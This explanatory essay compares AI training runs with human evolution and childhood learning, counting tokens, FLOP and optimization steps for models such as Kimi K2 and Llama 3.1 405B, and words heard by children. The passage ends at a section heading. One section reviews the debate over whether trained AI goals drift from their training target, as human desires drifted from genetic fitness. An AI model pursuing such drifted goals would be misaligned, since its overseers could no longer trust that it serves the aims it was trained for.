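# Comparing AI training runs with human evolution and a human childhood: data, computation and learning steps

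## The three processes and the question about them

The human brain evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and a person acquires knowledge over some decades of learning. In a training run, computers take weeks or months to turn a network of random numbers into a large AI model that can write, translate and program. People who try to predict how such models will behave often reason by analogy with either evolution or individual learning, and they disagree about which to use. Part of the disagreement is about how much data and computation each process uses, and whether those amounts help show how similar the processes are.

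### How each process works

A large language model is a neural network, in practice a very long chain of multiplications and additions. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. The numbers the network multiplies by are its parameters, or weights, and training means changing them. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. The weights start at random values, so the predictions are useless at first.

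Gradient descent is the method that improves them. It measures how wrong the network's output was on some example (the loss), works out for each weight how the loss would change if that weight were slightly larger, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

A network with a single weight can illustrate the procedure. Suppose it multiplies its input by *w*, that *w* starts at 1, and that the right answer for an input of 2 is 6. The output is 2, and the loss, taken as the square of the error, is 16. The slope of the loss is −16, so with a step size of 0.05 the weight rises by 0.8, to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the loss 5.76. A second step brings the weight to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.1. Training a language model adjusts billions of weights at once in the same way. The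 model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next, so the loss is 2.3 if that probability was 10 percent and 0.7 if it was 50 percent.

In pretraining, the first and usually the largest phase of a training run, the model learns in this way to predict the next piece of a large body of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and gradient descent changes the weights to make the better attempts more probable. The run trains the same network throughout.

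Natural selection changes the genomes of a population over generations. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the conditions for it, which *The selfish machine* lists as variation in traits, heritability of those traits, and differences in survival and reproduction that depend on them. Suppose that 1 percent of a population carries a gene variant and that carriers leave 1 percent more offspring than the rest. In the next generation the share of carriers is 0.01 × 1.01 ÷ 1.0001, or about 1.01 percent. The share grows because carriers had more young, without anything computing a slope. Natural selection and gradient descent are still closely related. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, points out that under a few assumptions the expected change in a trait follows the slope of fitness, much as the change in a weight follows the slope of the loss.

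Gradient descent calculates a correction for every parameter of the network itself, whereas natural selection has to shape an entire brain through a small genome. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, emphasize this difference in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

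Within-lifetime learning changes one brain between birth and death, largely by strengthening and weakening the connections between nerve cells. It also takes place inside evolution, which makes the two awkward to compare. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (the phrase refers to a feared sudden jump in AI capabilities), describes the sequence for an animal species. A generation is born, and its members together take many billions of learning steps over their lives. Then they die, everything they learned is lost, and the balance of traits in the species shifts slightly. Humans differ in that culture passes some of the learning to the next generation.

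A newborn brain is far from random, because the genome has already built much of it. In *AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the example of a zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth, too soon to have learned how. A prior is what a learner brings to its data before seeing any of it, and it makes some conclusions easier to reach than others. Someone who starts out thinking every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, and then sees three heads in a row, should put the chance of a fourth at 4 in 5. Someone who sees the same three heads after watching the coin land 49 times on each side should put it at about 51 percent. On one view of human learning, evolution supplied the equivalent of those earlier tosses. A network at the start of training also has a prior, since its designers chose an architecture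 that suits some patterns better than others, but its weights contain nothing from earlier experience.

### The units

A model reads text as tokens, each a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word newspaper column is roughly 1,000 tokens.

The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or one multiplication. Working out 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 takes three FLOP, two for the products and one for the sum. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second, and is easy to confuse with FLOP, the total number. A machine that runs at 1,000 FLOP/s for an hour performs 3.6 million FLOP.

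Changing billions of weights after every token would be wasteful, so the computer averages the slopes over a batch, a large number of tokens from many documents, and then changes the weights once. This update of all the weights is an optimization step. A run that reads a billion tokens in batches of a million takes 1,000 steps.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a thousand and a million are three orders of magnitude apart. Most quantities in this subject are so uncertain that a factor of two hardly matters, and estimates often aim only for the right power of ten. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College website, gives the example of a parent who calculates an upper limit on the words a child could hear by the age of four. The parent multiplies 100 words a minute by 60 minutes an hour, 12 hours a day, 365 days a year and 4 years to get 105,120,000, or about 10⁸.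 The parent considers the assumed rate of talk absurdly high and the true figure at least one or two orders of magnitude lower, which would mean 10 million words or fewer. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, and a trillion is 10¹², so even the inflated figure for the child is about four orders of magnitude smaller.

### The question and its stakes

Is a training run more like the evolution of the brain or one person's learning? Patel raised both comparisons with Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). One comparison was to the first thirteen to eighteen years of life, when a person learns a great deal but earns little, and the other was to evolution as a three-billion-year search. Sutskever saw some similarities to each, but also large differences. Shortly before, he had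 said that he did not think pretraining had any human counterpart.

The argument from size is that a training run belongs nearer to evolution because it takes in far more text than any person ever encounters, and so must be doing work that evolution has already done for the person. The reply is that the kind of process depends on what it changes and how, not on how much it consumes. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, took a moderate form of the first position in *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026), telling Patel that pretraining lies somewhere between human learning and human evolution. Pope takes the second position, objecting that evolution improved learners and then discarded them, which a training run does not do.

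The choice matters to people in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, because the two analogies suggest different forecasts about the goals a trained system will have. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes. Humans nevertheless pursue sex, fame, friendship and family life, use contraception, and rarely donate to sperm banks. In *A lot of people want kids*, another page of their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI goals to drift from the training target in the same way. They think an AI that cared about kindness only as humans care about genetic fitness would eventually invent things that do to kindness what birth control does to reproduction. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay by critics of the book, presents the evolution analogy as their support for the book's central thesis, that AIs trained by present methods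 will have preferences very different from human ones.

People who compare training with a single human life draw milder lessons. Pope (2022), in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as broadly capable as a person), observes that people's values have much in common with what they found rewarding as they grew up. Someone who grew up fond of dogs probably does not want a future without dogs, and would be unlikely to abolish them if given enormous power. Pope put rough weights on the evidence about how a trained system's values relate to its training target: 60 percent on human learning, 4 percent on evolution, and 36 percent on everything else, including economics, game theory and machine learning results. A later note shifted considerable weight from both analogies to machine learning. That seems the right direction, since experiments on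 actual models provide evidence about trained systems without relying on an analogy.

The two camps are closer than this contrast suggests. Pope accepts that people do not simply maximize the reward signals in their own brains, since most would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure but killed a family member. Yudkowsky and Soares caution against generic biological analogies and think gradient descent would fail to reproduce human friendship even in a training environment exactly like that of early humans. A contributor to the forum thread *Natural selection vs gradient descent* suggests some common ground, which is that a system trained on a reward need not end up with the explicit goal of maximizing that reward, or even know what the reward is. The contributor considers evolution a good illustration of this but thinks other examples would work as well. Some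 of what people use the evolution analogy to show therefore does not depend on the argument about size, though stronger forecasts about how far and how badly goals will drift depend on it more.

### What a comparison has to settle first

The first choice is what to count. Data, computation and learning steps are all reasonable measures, but one can change without the others, so a training run can look enormous by one measure and ordinary by another. Running the same text through a network twice doubles the FLOP and the optimization steps but adds no distinct text. A network with twice as many parameters needs about twice the FLOP to process the same tokens. Making batches ten times as large cuts the number of steps to a tenth without changing the number of tokens or FLOP.

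Childhood and evolution are also hard to measure in tokens. A count of the words a child hears leaves out seeing, touching and moving. Evolution involved no text, so comparing it with a training run requires another unit, such as the number of generations or the operations that all ancestral nervous systems performed. Even then, a generation of evolution and an update of a network are both steps only in a loose sense, because a generation includes a whole lifetime of learning.

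The comparison also depends on where each process is taken to start and end. A childhood might end at four, when most children speak well, or at eighteen. The evolution of the brain might begin with the first nervous systems or with the split from the other apes, and the count could include every animal alive at the time or only the direct ancestors of humans. A training run most obviously starts with the random network, but the count could also include the years researchers had already spent trying out designs and keeping those that worked. Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, separates an outer algorithm, which searches for a good way to learn, from the inner algorithm that does the learning. Under this division, the researchers' work corresponds to evolution and the training run to a lifetime. (Byrnes doubts even the first match, because people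 design most of the inner algorithm and can read it.) Buckman instead pairs the whole of gradient descent with evolution, and pairs human learning with what a finished model picks up from the text in front of it while in use, when its weights no longer change. Byrnes and Buckman therefore disagree about whether a training run corresponds to a lifetime or to evolution, and this disagreement doesn't depend on any numbers.

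People often do not state the purpose of the count. If the aim is to compare how much input learners need to reach some level of skill, then words against tokens is close to the right measurement, provided that the skills are comparable and the comparison specifies how to treat the prior. If the aim is to guess how much computation human-level AI might require, evolution's total can serve as a generous upper figure. Forecasts about goals depend on how a process forms goals, which a total in FLOP does not show. For example, a developer could use the same total on one large network or on a million small ones, each deleted after use.

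## Counting a training run: tokens, operations and optimization steps

AI companies mostly keep the size of their training runs secret, but some that release their models' weights also publish enough figures to calculate it. One is Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that released the language model Kimi K2 in 2025. According to its technical report, *Kimi K2: Open Agentic Intelligence*, the model was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens in batches of 67 million, with about 32 billion parameters active for each token. Other companies have since released stronger models, but K2 is a useful example because we can calculate the number of operations and optimization steps from these three figures.

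### The example run

At three quarters of a word per token, 15.5 trillion tokens are about 11.6 trillion English words. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 88,000 years to read them. The conversion is approximate because some of the text is program code and mathematics, but the order of magnitude is right.

The number of operations comes from a standard approximation:

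FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of FLOP each weight requires per token, 2 to make the prediction and 4 to learn from it. A weight connects one unit of the network to another. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies the signal from the first unit by the weight and adds the product to a running total at the second unit, which takes 2 FLOP. It then works backwards from the loss to find the slopes, starting at the output. By the time it reaches this weight, it has already calculated how the loss would change if the total at the second unit were slightly higher. It multiplies that slope by the signal to get the slope for the weight, then adds the result to the slopes from the other tokens in the batch, which takes 2 more FLOP. The last 2 FLOP are for multiplying the same slope by the weight and adding the product to a total for the first unit, which the computer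 needs to find the slopes in the layer before.

For K2 the formula gives 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It leaves out the operations that compare each token with earlier ones, because these multiply signals by other signals rather than by weights. K2 processed most of its text in stretches of 4,096 tokens, and at that length the comparisons add less than a tenth to the total. The formula also omits weight updates, which happen only once per batch.

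The formula counts only active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token. K2 has about a trillion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its weights sit in separate blocks called experts. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 384 experts, and a small selector sends each token to eight of them. One additional expert handles every token. The remaining experts do no computation for that token. Using all trillion parameters in the formula would give about 10²⁶ FLOP, more than thirty times too many.

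Dividing 15.5 trillion tokens by 67 million per batch gives about 231,000 optimization steps.

Llama 3.1 405B is a good comparison because it has no experts, so it uses all 405 billion weights for every token. Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 15.6 trillion training tokens. The formula yields 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure listed by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. Meta started with batches of 4 million tokens and increased them to 16 million, which implies a little over a million steps. The two models were trained on almost the same amount of text, but Llama's training took about thirteen times as many operations as K2's and about five times as many steps.

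### Why developers use so many tokens

A developer with a fixed budget of operations can train a large model on a modest amount of text or a smaller model on more. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predict the loss for each combination. The best known comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), found that one of its published fits did not match the underlying data well, and estimated it again:

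loss = 1.82 + 482 ÷ N^0.348 + 2085 ÷ D^0.366

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 1.82 is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because text is not perfectly predictable. The next term shrinks as the model grows, and the last one as the data grows.

Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same amount as K2, to train an ordinary model without experts. Hoffmann and colleagues found that about 20 tokens per parameter gave the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. Here that means about 158 billion parameters and 3.2 trillion tokens, for which their formula predicts a loss of 1.94. If the developer instead trains 32 billion parameters on 15.5 trillion tokens, the predicted loss is 1.96. Both models would give the correct next token a probability of about 14 percent (a geometric average), although the smaller one is trained on about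 five times as many tokens. These predictions are only illustrative, since the researchers fitted the formula to much smaller models, but they show how little the loss depends on the exact split between parameters and tokens.

Model size has a much larger effect on the computation needed after training. A finished model answers users without learning from them, so it needs only 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. If it processes 100 trillion tokens over its lifetime, the model with 158 billion parameters will use about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the one with 32 billion about 6.4 × 10²⁴. The difference is more than eight times the whole training budget. A company that expects heavy use therefore has good reason to choose a smaller model and train it on more text than would give the lowest loss for that budget. The text itself is inexpensive because most of it already exists, so the main expense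 of adding a token is processing it.

K2 was trained on about 480 tokens per active parameter, and Llama 3.1 405B on about 39. The aim of reducing serving costs explains only part of this difference, because mixture-of-experts models do best with more text per active parameter than dense models, even when serving costs are ignored.

A large token count is therefore weak evidence about how much text a network needs to reach a given level. In the worked example, a developer could have used a fifth of the text for almost the same result. Even so, 3.2 trillion tokens is still an enormous amount, and price cannot explain why a model needs trillions of tokens at all. (Researchers who train models on limited data study that problem directly.)

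### What determines the number of steps

The number of optimization steps also reflects practical choices. A slope averaged over a few tokens is noisy, and one averaged over many is more accurate, so larger batches allow fewer steps. They also let more chips work at the same time, which shortens the run. The benefit runs out once the average is already accurate. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, described the trade-off for reaching a given loss with a simple equation:

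(S ÷ S_min − 1) × (D ÷ D_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps and D is the amount of data processed. S_min is the fewest steps that could suffice if batches were enormous, and D_min is the least data that could suffice if batches were tiny. To reach the same model quality, a developer who uses 10 percent more data than D_min needs 11 times S_min steps, while one who uses twice D_min needs only twice S_min. Moving from the first choice to the second raises the data by about 80 percent and cuts the steps by more than 80 percent.

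K2's step count of 231,000 thus depends partly on how many chips Moonshot wanted to run in parallel. Published runs of this size usually take roughly 200,000 to a million steps, but a developer willing to train for longer could take many more steps to produce a similar model.

### The largest runs

K2 was a fairly small run by the standards of the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates the computation in other runs from parameters and tokens where the developer has published them. Otherwise it may multiply the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and the share of their capacity that the run used. For example, 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at 40 percent of capacity.

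When neither kind of information exists, Epoch AI sometimes infers the total from a model's scores on standard tests, since models trained with more operations tend to score higher. Epoch AI tested this method on models whose true totals it knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range from 1.1 to 5. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP against a true figure of 1.0 × 10²⁴.

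| Model | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | High-precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High-precision |

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 170 times as many as the example run. It also estimates that the number of operations used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent range of four to six. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so growth at that rate would have brought the largest run to about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026. But Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in September 2026. Companies may have done larger runs without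 disclosing them, or the growth of single runs may have slowed.

A newer and better model does not always come from a larger training run. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that OpenAI probably used fewer operations to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, released some months earlier. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had found that it could improve a model more by adding reinforcement learning to a smaller one than by doing a larger pretraining run, and it lacked the time to do that much reinforcement learning on a model as big as GPT-4.5.

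Anthropic supplied stronger evidence in December 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining losses in an article on how to measure AI progress. He and his co-founder Sam McCandlish also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and many took far less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of the models below that threshold advanced the state of the art. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models.

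The claim covers "most" released models, so some of the largest may be exceptions, and it does not cover the stronger models that Anthropic uses internally. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification attributed to McCandlish in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The claim may not apply to other companies. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, although he cannot see their figures.

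Outsiders had expected larger numbers. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the discussion that backslashN began, had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After the disclosure, he worked through a figure a quarter as large. He also noted that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, could still have exceeded 10²⁶ without contradicting the disclosure. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Mythos took about 10²⁷, based on Anthropic's computing capacity. Greenblatt labelled this speculation, and the disclosure neither confirms nor excludes it. Outside estimates for closed models could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of three or four.

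Kaplan attributes the low totals to better methods, which he says have improved models more than additional operations have in recent years. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP. If he is right, the number of operations in a run is a poor guide to how much the model has learned, since a later run can achieve more with the same number.

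### What to include in the count

The totals so far depend on where the run begins and ends and on what counts as data. K2 processed 15.5 trillion tokens in pretraining, and some of them may repeat, which matters only when counting data. Developers often train a model on their best sources several times. This makes little difference if the repeated share is small. If a tenth of K2's tokens came from text processed four times, the amount of distinct text would be only 7.5 percent lower than the token count. If a developer went through an entire collection four times, the distinct text would be a quarter of the token count.

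Synthetic text, which is written by an earlier model, is harder to classify. Moonshot used a language model to reword some of K2's sources so that the training data would present the same facts in different forms. In a test, an early version of K2 answered 23.8 percent of a set of short factual questions correctly after ten passes over the original text, and 28.9 percent after one pass over ten different rewordings. The rewordings count as new tokens, although they were meant to contain no new facts. At the other extreme, a strong model can write explanations or solutions that reflect what it learned from its own training data, so the new model benefits indirectly from text that is not in its training set. Anthropic lists synthetic data from other models among the sources for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it released in September 2026.

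Including the operations used to write model-written training text can raise the total slightly or a great deal. A model uses 2 FLOP per active parameter to write a token and 6 to train on one. If a model the size of K2 had written all of K2's training data, the writing would have added a third to the total. A model ten times as large would have made the total more than four times as high. The count could also include the training of the model that wrote the text. If that training had used as many operations as Llama 3.1 405B's, and all of them were attributed to K2, the total would be about fourteen times as high. Attributing all of them to K2 seems excessive, since a company would use such a model for many other purposes, but there is no obvious rule for dividing them. It is unclear how many of these operations Anthropic's figures include.

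Reinforcement learning used to be a negligible part of a training run. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that everything after pretraining took about 5,000 of the 2.8 million chip-hours used to train its model V3 in 2024, or 0.2 percent. A year later, it reported that post-training for V3.2 used more than 10 percent as much computation as pretraining. When xAI presented Grok 4, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much computation as pretraining. In these cases, leaving out the training after pretraining would at most halve the total.

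Counting only pretraining would leave out much of what the model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it can be used to separate out what the later phase adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, but 机器之心 reports scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 142.5 for o1 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140.5 on the index with no change in pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning may not account for all of the improvement, since companies also change other parts of training after pretraining.

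Reinforcement learning also makes data harder to count. The model writes most of the tokens itself as it attempts a task, and mainly receives the task and a score from outside. A run could therefore process trillions of additional tokens while taking in very little new text. Adding them to the 15.5 trillion would make sense as a measure of how much practice the model had, but would overstate how much it had read.

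Crashes and restarts matter little by comparison. Meta recorded 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, but the chips spent more than 90 percent of that time on useful training.

Experiments can increase the total far more. Before a large run, researchers train many smaller networks to compare designs, data mixtures and batch sizes. They also train models that their company never releases. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about 7 billion dollars on computing in 2024, including around 5 billion on research and development. Most of that 5 billion went to experiments and unreleased models, and a minority went to the final training runs of released models.

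Anthropic appears to be in a similar position. Its filing for a stock market listing shows about 8.95 billion dollars of spending on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least 5.93 billion of it paid for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The filing does not divide this sum between final runs and experiments. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, reports that Anthropic told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted on Simon Willison's blog, 2025). Epoch AI used similar statements to estimate that the run took 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the same cost per operation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost roughly 100 million dollars, and 5.93 billion would pay for dozens of them. Anthropic released far fewer models than that in the half-year, so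 including all of its research could raise the total per model by a factor of ten or more.

Whether to include the experiments depends on which process the training run is supposed to resemble. Under Byrnes's proposed division, the experiments belong to the search for a good way to learn, and only the final run is the learning itself. The experiments used separate networks, most of which the researchers discarded, so this work did not directly change the released model's weights. The experiments affected the model through the design, data and settings that the researchers chose for the final run.

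## Counting a childhood: words heard and sensory input

To estimate how many words a child hears before adolescence, researchers record a sample, count the words in it and scale up the result. They count every occurrence, so a toddler who hears "no" fifty times has heard fifty words. The estimates vary by a factor of two or three depending on the method, and by more than that between children, but all are small next to the trillions of words in a training run. Sensory input is much harder to count, and whether a four-year-old has taken in far more or far less than a language model depends on the unit.

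### How researchers count heard words

The American psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley published the best-known estimates in 1995. Their team visited 42 families for an hour a month over about two and a half years and recorded more than 1,300 hours of talk. They calculated that by the age of four a child in a professional family would have heard about 45 million words, and a child in a family on welfare about 13 million. According to LENA (2016), an organization that makes automatic recorders for this kind of research, the monthly hour covered about 0.25 percent of a child's waking time, so each transcribed word stood for about 400 words in the estimate. The groups were also small, with 13 professional families and 6 on welfare, and some parents may have talked more because a visitor was in the room.

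Day-long recorders avoid some of these problems. Gilkerson and colleagues used them with 329 families in the Denver area for a study published in 2017. Each child wore a small recorder in a pocket for 12 hours. Software then picked out the adult speech and estimated the number of words from the pattern of vowels and consonants. On 70 hours of transcribed audio, the software's total was 2 percent lower than the human transcribers' total. Children older than four months heard an average of about 12,600 adult words a day, or 4.6 million a year. These figures include speech the child overheard but leave out television and other children's speech.

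The length of a recording affects estimates of how many words a child hears. Researchers recorded the same 44 infants in hour-long videos and day-long audio, and found two to four times as many nouns per minute in the videos. A whole day includes many quiet stretches, and families may also talk more when they know a camera is running for an hour.

Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, starts from transcribed recordings of 42 children in two studies, one of them Hart and Risley's. The children heard an average of 1,537 words an hour. Twelve waking hours a day come to about 365 hours a month, so the monthly total is

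1,537 words an hour × 365 hours ≈ 561,000 words

At this rate a child hears 6.7 million words a year and about 27 million by the age of four. The Denver recordings imply about 18 million by the same age. Both figures are higher than the parent's guess of 10 million or fewer in *AI Learning Efficiency*.

Multiplying by the number of months assumes that children hear speech at a constant rate. Frank checked this in four other sets of recordings and found no significant change between 8 and 36 months. There is less evidence for older children, and the developers of the Denver software had validated it only up to age four. Totals for a whole childhood therefore mostly extend a toddler's rate into the school years.

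Language-model researchers most often use a figure from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on roughly as many words as a child hears. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) took a range of 2 to 7 million words a year from Gilkerson's study. Over twelve years that gives 24 to 84 million words, which they rounded up to a budget of 100 million. They also state that children hear fewer than 100 million words by age 13. The budget is generous for speech alone, since a child who hears 12,600 words a day would need almost 22 years to reach it.

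*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that reading two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year. A child who started reading that much at eight could pass 100 million words by 13. Frank's rough upper limit for a literate 20-year-old is 400 million words, heard and read. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (Houghton, Zhou and Pluth, 2026) uses a figure of about 350 million for an average college-age person.

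Transcripts of real childhoods are much smaller than any of these totals. CHILDES, the main archive of conversations with children, has only about 29 million English words, according to *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026). The paper's own data came from head-mounted cameras that young children in 20 families wore at home. Together the families supplied 2.8 million tokens. The largest single family supplied about 725,000, roughly a month of listening at Frank's average rate.

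### How much children differ

Frank's 2026 paper gives a range of 100,000 to a million words a month, with an approximate upper limit of 30 to 40 million by age three. Most children are well inside this range. In the transcribed recordings, a child one standard deviation above the average heard 1.71 times the average number of words an hour, and a child one standard deviation below heard about 58% of the average. If these rates persist, about two thirds of children hear between 12 and 35 million words by their third birthday. The extremes are further apart in a different sample of families with children aged two to four, where the average was about 18,000 adult words a day and the range was 3,177 to 45,478.

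Some of this spread comes from the choice of recording day. When the Denver families recorded twice, four weeks apart, the correlation between their two word counts was only 0.44, where 1 would mean the first count perfectly predicted the second. Averages over many families are much more reliable than a figure for one child.

Warstadt and colleagues report that the amount of speech adults address to children can vary by a factor of ten or more across cultures and social groups. Where adults seldom talk directly to small children, counting only addressed speech could leave out much of what the children hear. Researchers disagree about how much toddlers learn from overheard conversation.

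A child at the bottom of the range hears 100,000 words a month, or about 6 million by age five. Frank points out that such a child can still learn the rules of a new board game at school, so ordinary learning evidently takes fewer words than the average child hears.

### The data gap for the example run

K2's 15.5 trillion tokens are about 11.6 trillion words, or 116,000 childhoods at 100 million words each. A child who heard 10 million words a year would need about 1.2 million years to hear that many words, and a child at the Denver average would need about 2.5 million years.

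Other published conversions give different numbers of years because they assume different rates and training sets. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2026) takes 30,000 words a day from Hart and Risley, which is close to the rate for professional families, and counts each token as a word, so the 9 trillion training tokens of a small Llama model correspond to 821,250 years of listening. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, gives a much lower figure of 92,000 years for a person to learn language at ChatGPT's rate. At 5 to 10 million words a year, that would be between half a trillion and a trillion words, less than a tenth of K2's training text.

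The ratio also depends on which person K2 is compared with. K2's text is about 740,000 times what a child at the bottom of Frank's range hears by age 13, 430,000 times what an average four-year-old has heard, and 29,000 times the literate 20-year-old's 400 million words. In every case the gap is between four and six orders of magnitude, so the disagreements about children's input barely affect it.

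In 2023 Frank described a gap of three to five orders of magnitude, based on models trained on up to about a trillion tokens. The gap has widened since because developers train on more text, partly to make models cheaper to run. With K2's compute budget, training on 3.2 trillion tokens would have given almost the same loss, and even that is 24,000 childhoods of words.

The two learners also end up with different knowledge. K2's training text covers program code, mathematics and far more subjects than any thirteen-year-old has studied, and all of it counts towards the gap. Models trained on 100 million words can do well on some tests of grammar, so the gap does not measure how much more text a network needs to learn a language. Frank also points out that researchers usually test children on simple tasks with plenty of help and test models on complex reasoning. He still expects a large gap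 under fairer tests, because human adults, who have encountered far less language than models, pass most of the tests researchers give to models.

### LeCun's calculation

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that counting words leaves out most of what a child takes in. He compares the number of bytes that reach a child's brain through the eyes with the number in a model's training text. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a byte is eight bits, enough to store one letter.

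Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records the factors in one version of the calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 11 hours a day. Each eye has an optic nerve with about a million fibres, and LeCun assumes that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second. The total is

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 eyes × 1,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

*Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* quotes LeCun as estimating the training text at 10¹³ tokens of 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The child's sensory input is more than 50 times as large. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish the training text. LeCun concludes in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* that people gain most of their knowledge by observing and interacting with the world.

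He has used different factors at different times. In Le's notes, the text calculation also multiplies by three quarters of a word per token, which lowers the total to about 10¹³ bytes after rounding. A more recent version, in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, puts all the text on the internet at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes and the reading time at 400,000 years. A child who has taken in 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes would have received about 11 times that amount of data.

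Two bytes per token is a low figure. Two bytes can number 65,536 different tokens, but a typical English token takes about four bytes when written as letters. At four bytes per token, K2's training text comes to about 6.2 × 10¹³ bytes, and LeCun's four-year-old has taken in about 19 times as much.

The optic nerve's data rate is a much bigger source of uncertainty. LeCun's figure of 20 million bytes a second equals 160 million bits, while other estimates of the information in the nerve's signals range from about 1 to 10 million bits a second. At 10 million bits a second, the child takes in 7.2 × 10¹³ bytes by age four, only slightly more than K2's text. At 1 million, the total is about a ninth of K2's text.

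This correction treats the two sides unequally, because it reduces the visual signal to something closer to its information content but leaves the text uncompressed. Text can also be compressed a great deal, because a program that predicts the next token well can give short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. The scaling formula predicts a loss of 1.96 for K2's amount of text, or about 2.8 bits per token, compared with 32 bits for a token written out as letters. Compressed that far, K2's text would occupy about 5.5 × 10¹² bytes. The child would again have received more data than K2, by a factor of 13 at the higher nerve rate and 1.3 at the lower one. These ratios could also change, because nobody knows how much further a similarly good predictor could compress a child's visual experience.

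### From a billion bits a second to ten

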